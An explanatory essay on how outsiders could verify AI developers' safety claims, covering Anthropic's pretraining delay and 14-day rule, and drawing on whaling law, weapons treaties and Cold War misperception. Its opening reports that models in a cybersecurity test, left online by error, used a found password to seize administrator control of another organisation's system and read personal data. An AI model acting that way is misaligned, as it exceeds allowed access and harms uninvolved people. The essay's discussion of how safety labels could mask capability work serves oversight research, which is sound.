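An RL environment is a set of tasks for a model, with the tools it may use and a way to score the results. Anthropic paused some of these environments after its models reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that an error during tests with an outside partner left the test environment connected to the internet, and that four models spent between 10 and 34 hours in such sessions as a result. One found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system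 and read someone's personal data.

Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity evaluations and paused what it called higher-risk RL environments. When a developer removes an environment, the run can continue with others, such as mathematics or ordinary programming. The chips would still do the same mixture of inference and weight updates, so power measurements would not show the pause. A verifier would need dated lists of the environments in each run, and would have to ask how Anthropic decided which were "higher-risk".

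Anthropic suspended the evaluations for a safety reason, but doing so also meant that it did less safety testing for a time. An outsider who judged the company's commitment to safety by the number of tests it ran could have wrongly concluded that it had weakened.

### Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he gave two main reasons, "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". He said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. WPXI reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

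Other research and product launches continued. Anthropic had released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company had postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

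The run hadn't begun, although some headlines described the delay as a pause or halt in training. A power sensor can record the change when a developer stops a run, but outsiders can't tell that a run is late unless they already know the planned date.

#### How would anyone outside know?

techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay by a programmer who uses Anthropic's products, asks this question. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone will decide when its security and alignment are good enough to begin. The essay also points out that the announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and that its earlier warnings about AI often came close to a product launch or a financing event.

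The second point is weaker than the first. Anthropic launched models in September and November, filed its prospectus in October and listed its shares in November, so almost any announcement that autumn would have fallen near a commercial event. The rise in the share price on November 30 is also hard to interpret. techtrenches.dev notes that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forces index funds to buy it.

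The gap may also have an innocent explanation that has little to do with safety. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, the user Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and be moving on to post-training them. Developers don't have to start a new pretraining run as soon as the last one ends, so a six-week gap could be part of the normal cycle. In that case, Amodei's statement would be misleading even if every security improvement were real.

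Under both explanations, no large pretraining run would take place in November and December. Power measurements that confirmed this would support the claim about activity but wouldn't show which explanation was right. A plan or chip reservation that named November, written before Anthropic decided on the delay, would be much more useful for telling the explanations apart.

#### The share prospectus

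Anthropic had disclosed a delay five weeks before Amodei's essay. To sell shares to the public in the United States, a company has to file a registration statement called an S-1. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26 and said in it that it had recently delayed pretraining a new base model by over a month. NDTV reports that the purpose was to better protect the model's weights and the company's intellectual property from theft.

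The S-1 filing makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay for the November essay. Anthropic filed it before the planned start in November, so it can't have been a later excuse for a run that had failed to start on time. A false statement in a prospectus can also lead to lawsuits and penalties, which is why even techtrenches.dev believes that Anthropic moved something.

The filing is weaker evidence of why Anthropic delayed the run. The disclosure appeared in the section on risk factors, where companies list almost anything that might hurt the business. That section took up 93 of the 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic had to warn investors that delays could cost it revenue, whether it had delayed the run for safety or for several reasons at once. The stated purpose also seems to have widened. Reports of the filing mention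 theft, which threatens Anthropic's profits as well as public safety, while the essay adds alignment. Both could have been reasons from the start, and a planning document from October would show whether they were.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus as recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. He concluded that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would otherwise slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. A month later, Anthropic announced a delay and a waiting period that applied to no other company. So either the prospectus understated what Anthropic would do alone, as thezvi suspected, or the company's plans changed.

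#### Staff, employees and cloud providers

Anthropic has also moved employees to safety work, which is another reply to the sceptics. Dozens of people from technical teams have already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are due to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so these moves affect perhaps 3% of its staff, and probably a larger share of its researchers. A normal gap between pretraining runs wouldn't require them, so they are evidence for Amodei's account. However, the larger group had not yet moved when he announced the plan, and the company can move people back in January.

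A third reply is that an employee would expose a fake delay. Hundreds of people must know roughly when a large pretraining run is due, because they prepare its data, code and chips. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that using such a public statement as cover for racing ahead would provoke somebody to report it. This is a good argument against a complete lie, since one dated schedule could disprove it and employees could report it to a securities regulator. The argument is less convincing if the delay had mixed motives. An engineer who thought the run would have slipped to January anyway would have an opinion about the schedule rather than proof of wrongdoing, and outsiders could learn little from such employees' silence.

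The companies that rent chips to Anthropic may be the outsiders best placed to tell what it uses them for. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on computing from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $31 billion from Microsoft, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, and it must pay "regardless of actual usage". It therefore had a strong reason to keep using the chips during the delay. The cloud companies' records might show whether a large pretraining run was under way, but Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic, so they aren't impartial.

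Outsiders would learn more from how the chips were used instead. Using most of the capacity set aside for November to post-train the next commercial models would support the natural-cycle explanation, while using much of it for alignment experiments would support Amodei's. METR's embedded team is better placed to find out than anyone else outside the company.

### The 14-day rule

In the same essay, Amodei announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier" before using the model in research meant to improve the capabilities of future models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei has said the company may lengthen the period.

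The rule is meant to interrupt a feedback loop in which each new model helps researchers build a better one even faster. During the wait, researchers can keep working with older, weaker models. The exemption gives safety teams two weeks to study the new model before researchers start using it to build its successor.

Some breaches would be obvious from the logs, such as a pretraining team using the new model on the fifth day to design a more efficient architecture. Other cases would require someone to judge the purpose of the work. For example, a safety team might ask the new model to make the company's monitoring software run on half as many chips. Better monitoring is safety work, but if the software uses as much computation as OpenAI's does, the change would free computation equal to about a tenth of the inference being monitored, and researchers could use it for capability experiments.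 The same programming tricks might also speed up RL. The team could sincerely claim the exemption even though its work would make the next model arrive sooner.

Someone also has to decide when the 14 days begin. Staff can use a checkpoint while training continues, so the company could start the count at an early checkpoint and finish the wait before the final version exists. It could also decide that a modest improvement doesn't advance the frontier, so no wait applies.

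For now, Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research. techtrenches.dev reports that Amodei suggested an evaluator could judge this, but that he didn't say whether anyone would check the 14 days or publish a log of the jobs that used the model. Anthropic could make its experiment much more informative by giving METR's team the complete log. Evaluators would need to see every job, including those Anthropic had labelled as safety work, because the disputed cases would be among them.

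A simpler rule would ban all internal use of a new model for 14 days. Nobody would have to judge what each use was for, but the safety team couldn't test the model when test results could matter most. Anthropic might do better to narrow the exemption, allowing tests of the new model itself during the wait but not its use as an assistant in other research. The monitoring project would then have to wait, and an evaluator would have fewer borderline cases to settle.

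### A legal wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait from every frontier developer. Under his proposal, developers could not use a model "with significantly greater capabilities" to help improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that period substantially.

A law would move these decisions from the developer to officials, who would still have to interpret "significantly greater" and decide which uses enhance a later model. They would also face more pressure than Anthropic's experiment creates. A researcher can often postpone an experiment for two weeks, but a company that feared losing its lead after two months without its best model would have a much stronger reason to describe capability research as safety work.

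techtrenches.dev notes that Amodei's essay names no bill or sponsor for the waiting period. The essay also objects that such rules would favour companies like Anthropic, which can afford the testing and the wait more easily than a smaller competitor trying to catch up. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to support the law, although the law would slow Anthropic's own research too.

### How much time the measures would gain

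The AI Futures Project has used its forecasting model to estimate the effect of each measure. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the group looks at two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research at the level of the best human researchers, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Median delay to fully automated AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
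|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, applied throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week delay of pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The delay holds up one run while the company's other research continues. A waiting period applies to each new AI model, so its effects can add up.

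Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" compared with the few months that usually separate the leading American companies. A company could give up a large part of its lead over a competitor and still hardly change when somebody builds a dangerous system, so both estimates could be right.

The modelled figures are medians from wide distributions, and Lifland describes those for the longer wait as highly uncertain. They are also based on the generous assumption that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement in a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models that are significantly more capable, and a company could stay below that threshold by releasing its improvements in small steps. If each new model speeds up research only a little, keeping it out of research for two months would set a developer back only slightly and delay the milestones by less than modelled.

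The group favours pausing AI research as soon as possible to make time for an international agreement, and it prefers caps on research computing to limits that depend on a model's capabilities. It still rates the 14-day rule as more useful than the pretraining delay that made the headlines, provided that Anthropic keeps applying the rule. Outsiders would need the job logs to know whether it does.

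## How treaties and courts have judged a declared purpose

Even with a complete log of the jobs that used Anthropic's new model, someone would have to decide which of them were really safety work. Judges and diplomats have faced similar decisions about whaling, toxic agents and nuclear explosions, where an operator could give an acceptable reason for an activity that might also serve a forbidden purpose.

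### Japan's research whaling

The international whaling convention of 1946 lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and exempts such whaling from its other limits. The exemption became more important in 1982, when the International Whaling Commission, which administers the convention, adopted a moratorium that set commercial catches at zero. Japan objected but withdrew its objection in 1986. In the first season after the moratorium took effect for Japan, it began a research programme called JARPA, which killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales over 18 years. A second programme, JARPA II, began in November 2005 with much higher targets, a year before the commission's scientists held their final review of JARPA.

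Australia sued Japan in 2010, calling its JARPA II whaling programme a cover for commercial whaling. Japan replied that it was studying the Antarctic ecosystem and competition between whale species, and needed data from the whales' stomachs and other internal organs. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether the programme was for purposes of scientific research, as the whaling convention required.

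#### The court's test

For most of the case, Japan argued that the court should step in only if the decision to grant permits was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, it accepted the stricter standard that the decision had to be objectively reasonable. The court agreed that the answer couldn't depend simply on how Japan saw its own programme.

The judges asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. They did not define "scientific research", but found that JARPA II involved it because the programme collected and analysed data systematically. The outcome therefore depended on whether the design and implementation were reasonable.

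To answer it, the judges looked at Japan's choice to kill whales rather than study them alive, the target catch and how Japan had calculated it, the actual catch, the time frame, the scientific results and the cooperation with other researchers. They did not ask whether the objectives were important or whether another design would have been better. But they expected Japan, which had granted the permits, to explain the basis for its decision, so a gap in the explanation counted against Japan.

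Mixed motives did not disqualify the programme. The convention allows the sale of meat from research whaling, and the court accepted that governments often pursue several goals. But the court said the "research objectives alone must be sufficient to justify the programme", so Japan could not raise money or keep its fleet at work by killing more whales than the research reasonably required.

#### Sample sizes, catches and results

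Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales a year, roughly twice as many as in the last years of the first programme, and to start killing two larger species.

| Species | Annual target | Actual catch | Main problem with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minke | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in the first season, about 450 a year on average, 103 in 2012–13 | The research plan explained few of the choices that led to it |
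| Fin | 50 | 18 in the first seven seasons | Japan's own calculations called for at least 131 a year for one central measurement |
| Humpback | 50 | None | The same calculations called for at least 131 a year |

The number of whales a study needs depends on how small a change the researchers want to detect and how soon. Japan measured, among other things, the share of mature female minke whales that were pregnant. To detect a decline of 1.5% a year from a starting share of 90%, the researchers needed 663 whales a year if they allowed six years, but 87 a year if they allowed twelve. They chose six years for minke whales and twelve for the other two species.

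The court did not find six years unreasonable in itself. But Japan first said that the period matched the programme's six-year review, then dropped that explanation for another, and its own expert witness called the period arbitrary. The different periods also made little sense in a study of competition between species, since after six years reviewers would have had useful data on only one of them. For most measurements Japan didn't explain in the plan why it had picked one value over another, yet the choices consistently led to about 850 whales. The judges thought this supported Australia's argument that Japan had settled on the total first and worked backwards.

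Japan's failure to meet its catch targets raised further doubts. Japan attributed the shortfall in minke whales to sabotage by anti-whaling activists and a fire aboard its main ship. The court found it plausible that sabotage had reduced some catches, but noted that Japan had caught only 505 and 551 minke whales in the two seasons before the incidents Japan described. Japan took no humpbacks because the commission's chair had asked it not to, and its main ship couldn't haul the larger fin whales aboard. Even so, Japan never revised its objectives or its targets. Its argument that the smaller catches could still produce useful science gave the judges another reason to doubt that it had needed 850 whales.

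By the time of the judgment, the programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales. Japan could cite two peer-reviewed papers, one using data from seven whales and the other from two. Neither paper addressed the programme's objectives. Japan also had no studies showing that it had considered replacing some of the killing with other methods, such as taking small tissue samples from live whales.

#### A ruling that didn't depend on motive

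The court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research. It ordered Japan to revoke them and grant no more under that programme.

The judges discussed evidence about motive. They said that funding seemed to have influenced the programme's design, and quoted a Japanese official who had called the programme necessary for a stable supply of minke meat. But they saw no need to decide whether JARPA II was commercial whaling. They read the convention as applying its ordinary limits to all whaling except subsistence whaling by aboriginal peoples and whaling that qualified as research. Because JARPA II failed the research test, the limits applied regardless of Japan's motives.

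UK Human Rights Blog's *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program* (2014) reported that the court had found that Japan ran the programme "for logistical and political considerations, rather than scientific research", but the judgment uses similar words only about why Japan caught so few fin and humpback whales.

A ruling on fit also applies to only one programme. In *Australia v. Japan*, Payne (2014) points out that the decision didn't affect Japan's hunt in the northern Pacific or rule out future whaling that met the convention's requirements. Japan could respond with a better-designed programme, and a critic who thought the science had always been a pretext would have to challenge the new programme from the beginning.

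### Types and quantities

Two weapons treaties apply a similar test to dangerous materials. A laboratory that develops vaccines may need the same bacteria as one that develops weapons, so a complete ban would stop medical work. The Biological Weapons Convention therefore prohibits biological agents and toxins only in types and quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross. A small sample of a dangerous bacterium might suit a vaccine project, but several tonnes would not, even if the laboratory's director sincerely wanted to make vaccines.

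Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it meets two separate conditions. Its owner must intend it for a permitted purpose, and the types and quantities must be consistent with that purpose. A stockpile too large for its purpose therefore counts as a weapon even if the owner's intentions are good.

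The treaties differ greatly in how anyone could check a declared purpose. According to *Information About the Convention*, a summary by India's national authority (NACWC), members of the chemical convention must declare any chemical weapons, production facilities and other sites designed for developing such weapons within 30 days after the convention takes effect for them. OPCW inspectors can then visit declared sites and compare what they find with the declarations. The biological convention has 189 members but no inspectorate, so even if all members agree that an agent must suit a peaceful purpose, they have no routine way to learn how much of it a suspected biodefence laboratory holds.

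The chemical convention is a better model for AI than the biological one, because a rule that safety work must be of a suitable type and size would achieve little if nobody could check either. Quantity is also a weaker guide to purpose in biology than in chemistry, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a small one. This problem is more extreme for model weights.

### Explosions that could be peaceful

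In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Both countries had also explored civil uses for nuclear explosions, such as excavation. A White House paper in the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* called the weapons treaty incomplete without a second treaty on peaceful explosions. Without the second treaty, either country could have tested a larger weapon and declared that the explosion was for civil use.

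The negotiators couldn't determine a nuclear explosive's purpose by examining the device. The U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty* says there is "no essential distinction" between the technology of a nuclear explosive for war and one for peace. The department's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* says the two sides tried hard to allow larger civil explosions without giving either side a military benefit, but failed. They therefore set the same 150-kiloton limit for both kinds of explosion.

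They also classified explosions by location. Any explosion at a declared weapons site counted as a weapons test, and any explosion elsewhere came under the new treaty, whatever the country called it. Because the size limit was the same in both places, a country couldn't carry out a larger weapons test by calling it a civil project.

The *PNE Treaty* (1976) allowed groups of explosions totalling up to 1,500 kilotons, provided that no single explosion exceeded 150 kilotons. A country could use a group to hide an oversized or undeclared explosion, so the original protocol required more checks as the group's planned total rose.

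| Planned total | Checks under the 1976 protocol |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 kilotons | Declared data, compared with measurements from outside the country |
| 100 to 150 kilotons | Observers on site if both sides agree that they are needed |
| 150 to 500 kilotons, groups only | Observers on site, with the right to measure each explosion |
| 500 to 1,500 kilotons, groups only | The same, plus a local network of seismometers to detect extra explosions |

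The treaty still required each side to declare the purpose of an explosion in advance, and observers could confirm that the buildings and equipment on site were consistent with that purpose. Under an agreed statement, neither developing nuclear explosives nor connecting weapons-test instruments to a civil explosion counted as a peaceful application. Observers could therefore look for specific evidence, and the size limit would still apply if they misjudged the purpose.

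The drawback was that neither country could carry out a larger civil explosion, however useful. The treaty also took more than 14 years after its signing to take effect. It did so in December 1990, with a new protocol that required advance notice of every peaceful explosion above 35 kilotons.

### Applying the tests to a training run

Suppose a developer announces a safety test of how well criminals could train its newest model to hack if they stole the weights. The plan assumes the criminals could rent 1,000 chips for 30 days. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40% of that speed, the criminals would have about 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer's own run uses 20,000 such chips for 30 days, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

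An assessor who followed the whaling judgment would ask why the test needs 20 times as much computation as the attack it imitates. The developer could reasonably answer that it runs the training three times, because a single result could be luck, and uses twice the attack's computation each time, because the criminals might have better methods. Those reasons would justify about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, leaving 70% of the run unexplained.

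The developer could instead say that it was worried about a hostile government with 6,700 chips, in which case three repetitions would account for the whole run. This may be a sensible assumption, but a developer that had already decided to use 20,000 chips could also have chosen the attacker to fit. The assessor would want a plan written before the run that named the government and explained the number. If the plan named criminals and the developer mentioned a government only after the assessor's first question, the assessor should give the new explanation as little weight as Japan's second account of its six-year period.

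The testing in a run can also be too small for the run's stated aim. If the developer tried the trained model on only ten hacking tasks, the result would be too imprecise to guide a decision about security. A huge training run followed by such a small test would suggest that the developer didn't design the run around the test.

Outsiders can also check the results. A test of this kind should produce measurements of hacking ability throughout training and a conclusion about how well the developer must protect the weights. On 20,000 chips, the run would take about a day and a half to use as much computation as the criminals had. If the hacking scores stopped rising on the second day, but staff continued the run for four more weeks and wrote no report, the developer would need to explain what it was still trying to learn. A missing report would be weaker evidence in the first week after the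 run, when staff might still be writing it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's standard on quantity can also be applied to the finished model. Testers may need a few copies of the altered weights on isolated machines. Thousands of copies running in the research department would be too many for a test, even if the training run had been the right size.

If the explanations fail, the assessor can conclude that the declared test doesn't justify the run. The assessor can't conclude from this that the developer lied or secretly wanted a hacking product, because it might have planned badly or had spare chips. A rule could still have consequences if it followed the court's reading of the whaling convention and counted anything outside the safety exemption towards the ordinary limit on capability research. Regulators would then not have to prove what the developer wanted.

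The negotiators of the nuclear treaty would probably have put the same limit on every run. A ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would stop this run without any argument about criminals or governments, and the developer would gain nothing by relabelling it. Like other AI rules that ignore purpose, the ceiling would also stop an honest test of what a hostile government could do.

### Where the comparison fails

The most important difference is that a training run leaves behind a model that can be reused. A nuclear explosive works once, and a dead whale can't be used in a larger hunt, but a developer can copy a model's weights and put them to a new use the same day. A run could therefore pass every test of fit, with a modest size, a good plan and a useful report, and still leave the developer with a model that its product team wants. The judges could assess JARPA II from what Japan had done at sea, but an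 assessor of a training run would have to keep tracking what happens to the weights. Harack and colleagues expect the risk of later misuse to remain the main obstacle to agreements in which one state shares AI knowledge or resources with another, even after five years of work on verification. The same risk applies when a safety team gives its model to another team in the same company.

Courts are also slow. Almost four years passed between Australia's application and the judgment, and Japan kept whaling in the meantime. The 2014 order to revoke the permits was still useful because it protected whales in later seasons. An order to stop a training run would come far too late after four years, and an order to delete the weights would work only if the developer had kept track of every copy.

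Outsiders could count whales and measure explosions more easily than they can count computing operations. Harack and colleagues note that states can't reliably learn the details of one another's computing without cooperation. A limit in FLOP also allows more capable models as training methods improve, whereas a limit of 150 kilotons allows the same explosive power now as it did in 1976.

A test of fit also needs some agreement about how much the declared purpose requires. Both sides in the whaling case accepted the equation that Japan used to calculate its sample sizes, so they could argue about its inputs. There is no comparable equation for how much training a worst-case hacking test needs, and an honest developer may want a more thorough test than a sceptic would think necessary. Assessors can identify a run that is 20 times too large more confidently than one that is twice too large,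 but an extra 10²⁴ FLOP could be enough to train a valuable product.

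## How misreadings of intent arise

A run that is too large for its stated purpose is evidence against that purpose, but observers must judge how strong the evidence is. Two people can study the same run and announcement and reach opposite conclusions. Some disagreements come from mistakes in weighing evidence, which observers can catch with simple arithmetic. Others come from what observers already believe about the company or country that operates the chips.

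### A worked example

This example uses invented figures and, for simplicity, leaves out capability research. Suppose an observer knows that, of 500 earlier runs, 100 were for preparing a model for deployment and 400 were for safety testing. Before learning anything about a new run, the observer should estimate a 20% probability that it is for deployment preparation, which is odds of 1 to 4.

The observer then learns that the new run is a large RL run. Among earlier runs, 60% of deployment runs were large RL runs, compared with 20% of safety tests. This threefold difference raises the odds of deployment to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%, so safety testing is still the better guess.

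Next, a power sensor shows the chips alternating between inference and weight updates. Every large RL run in the example produces this trace whatever its purpose, so the odds stay at 3 to 4.

Finally, an employee of a cloud provider mentions that the developer has reserved capacity for customers. Suppose such reports accompany 60% of large RL runs for deployment and 5% of those for safety testing. The report is twelve times as likely under deployment preparation, which brings the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. (An evaluator who saw the booking in the company's own records could give it more weight than this second-hand report deserves.)

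| What the observer knows | Matching deployment runs | Matching safety tests | Probability of deployment preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| It is a large RL run | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| The power trace looks like RL | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| Someone reports reserved customer capacity | 36 | 4 | 90% |

An observer who went to great trouble to install the sensor may feel that the recording must mean something, and mistakenly count the power trace as further evidence of deployment. If they multiply the odds by three again, they reach 9 to 4, or 69%, even though the trace gave them no information about the run's purpose.

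Britain and Norway made a mistake of this kind in April 1940. They detected German ships moving towards Norway and expected them to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic. The ships' course seemed to confirm this, but it fit an invasion of Norway equally well, and Germany did invade.

Another mistake is to ignore the starting odds. Large RL is three times as likely under deployment preparation as under safety testing, but this makes deployment preparation 75% likely only if the two purposes were equally common to begin with. At a research institute where safety tests outnumber deployment runs by 40 to 1, all the evidence in the table would still leave the probability of deployment preparation at 47%. At a company where deployment runs outnumber safety tests by 4 to 1, large RL alone would raise that probability to 92%, and an observer who accepted the label "safety test" without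 further evidence would usually be wrong.

Observers rarely have 500 earlier cases to count, so their starting odds often reflect their opinion of the operator. Someone who distrusts a company starts with high odds of a worrying purpose and then reads each ambiguous fact as confirmation, while someone who admires it does the reverse. The dispute over Anthropic's delayed pretraining run is partly like this, because the absence of a run in November fits both sides' explanations. Observers can partly guard against this bias by writing down, before the evidence arrives, what they would expect to see under each purpose.

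### Why rivals expect the worst

Governments have long had to judge the intentions behind one another's weapons, and political scientists have studied how they misjudge them. A central idea in this research is the security dilemma, in which many of the means a state uses to increase its own security reduce the security of others (Jervis, 1978, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*). Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to protect its shipping, but the same navy could threaten Germany's trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, Britain saw it as directed against Britain.

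A developer that trains a model to hack in order to test its defences could alarm a competitor in much the same way. A developer that moves its chips to a sealed site to prevent theft could too, because a sealed site would also be a good place to hide a project.

The dilemma is worse for those who would be badly hurt by a mistake. Jervis contrasts Britain after the Napoleonic Wars, which could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions, with Austria, which had strong neighbours and might already be in grave danger by then. If their leads are as narrow as Amodei estimates, the top American AI companies are closer to Austria's position.

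The dilemma almost disappears when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones, because peaceful states can then recognise each other. A fixed fortress can't invade anyone, though it can free an army to attack elsewhere. Some safety work, such as building a filter that blocks dangerous requests, resembles a fortress. A worst-case test is more like a tank, which an army could use to attack or defend.

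When observers can't tell an activity's purpose from its type, they often look at its quantity. In January 1939, Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Germany was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons. The judges in the whaling case reasoned similarly about Japan's catch. Chamberlain's suspicion was justified, but Jervis warns that such inferences are especially likely to be wrong because states underestimate how threatening they look to others. A government that considers its own military plainly defensive will see no innocent reason for a neighbour to arm against it, so it will arm faster and give the neighbour more reason to be afraid.

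People also tend to see a rival as more unified and deliberate than it is. In the late 1880s, the United States and Germany were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their representatives on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume its own representatives were following instructions and that the other side's behaviour was official policy.

The same could happen with an AI company. Suppose its safety team persuades the chief executive to pause a training run, and the next week 20,000 chips arrive under a contract the finance department signed a year earlier. A competitor might conclude that the pause was a cover for expansion. Staff would know that the people who arranged the pause had never spoken to those who ordered the chips. Outsiders see only the decisions, so they naturally look for a single plan that explains them all.

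This does not mean that suspicion is usually mistaken. Jervis (1988) wrote in *War and Misperception* that no definitive conclusion was possible about how misperception affects war, because both take so many forms. Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* being surprised that Jervis did not think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War. If two rivals really want to dominate each other, accurate information will confirm their fears.

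### Technology that is hard to tell apart and costly to inspect

Better inspection can help correct honest mistakes, but it is more practical for some technologies than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 weapons technologies to learn why states managed to limit some and not others. It focuses on how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when the uses are hard to distinguish, but if the technology is used everywhere, that access also reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

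| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and combat aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Production of nuclear fuel: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and, from the 1970s, space weapons: almost no agreements |

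Nuclear technology can be inspected even when its purpose is hard to determine. The same equipment can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but an inspector who sees all of it learns little about the rest of a country's armed forces.

In talks on anti-satellite weapons that began in 1978, the Soviet Union repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The United States regarded the shuttle as civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. It also worried that Soviet satellites might conceal weapons. By 1984 the Reagan administration had concluded that inspections could reveal too much about other American military and civilian uses of space. Each government could therefore have been sincere about its own spacecraft and still have had reason to suspect the other's.

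Vaynman and Volpe place AI in this hardest category and expect attempts to limit military AI systems to fail. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead, though a state could then respond only after the damage is done. But their forecast covers AI in general, and a large training run is easier to find than most software.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places frontier computing somewhere between missiles and biotechnology. A cluster of thousands of chips needs buildings, power and cooling that outsiders can see. But the same cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence work and the military. An inspector who checks a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power.

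Daley argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. The operator worries about what the inspector's AI tools might deduce from the data, so it provides less. The inspector is then less certain and asks for more. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so each government's number depended partly on how much doubt it would accept. The treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests.

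A refusal to admit inspectors is poor evidence of cheating. If every cheating operator and nine in ten honest ones would refuse, a refusal multiplies the odds that an operator is cheating by only about 1.1. Treating a refusal as proof of cheating is the same mistake as inferring a run's purpose from its power trace.

### Able Archer

In November 1983, NATO staff rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Rehearsing a launch involves many of the same messages and routines as preparing one, and a state planning a surprise attack might disguise it as an exercise. Tensions were already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner two months earlier and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany.

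In 1981, Soviet intelligence began collecting signs of a surprise nuclear attack in an operation known as RYaN. Its officers in London had instructions to watch for things like lights on late in government buildings. Officials work late for many reasons, so the lights were weak evidence of an attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, later said that his colleagues sent alarming reports to Moscow without believing them. Moscow had asked for signs of an attack, and a long list of weak signs can look like a strong case to someone who doesn't know how often each appears in peacetime.

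During Able Archer, Soviet forces put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Just as the Soviets had to interpret the exercise, American analysts then had to judge whether the alert was a sign of real fear, a routine precaution or an attempt to influence Western opinion. In May 1984, US intelligence analysts concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war. A presidential advisory board criticised that conclusion in 1990 and thought the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger".

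Historians still disagree about what Soviet leaders believed during Able Archer. Nate Jones, who has published many of the declassified records, considers the danger real. Simon Miles, who used archives from the former Warsaw Pact countries, argued in 2020 that Soviet leaders knew they were watching an exercise and did not expect an attack. Able Archer is therefore weak evidence that a misread test almost started a nuclear war. It is better evidence that questions about intent can stay open for decades, even when scholars have access to both sides' files.

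### The biodefence projects of 2001

In September 2001, *The New York Times* reported that the United States had been secretly studying how an enemy might make and use biological weapons. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb for spreading germs, without putting live germs in them. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to see whether others could do so unnoticed, and used it to grow harmless bacteria. Another agency planned to produce a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines, because Russian scientists had reported making one.

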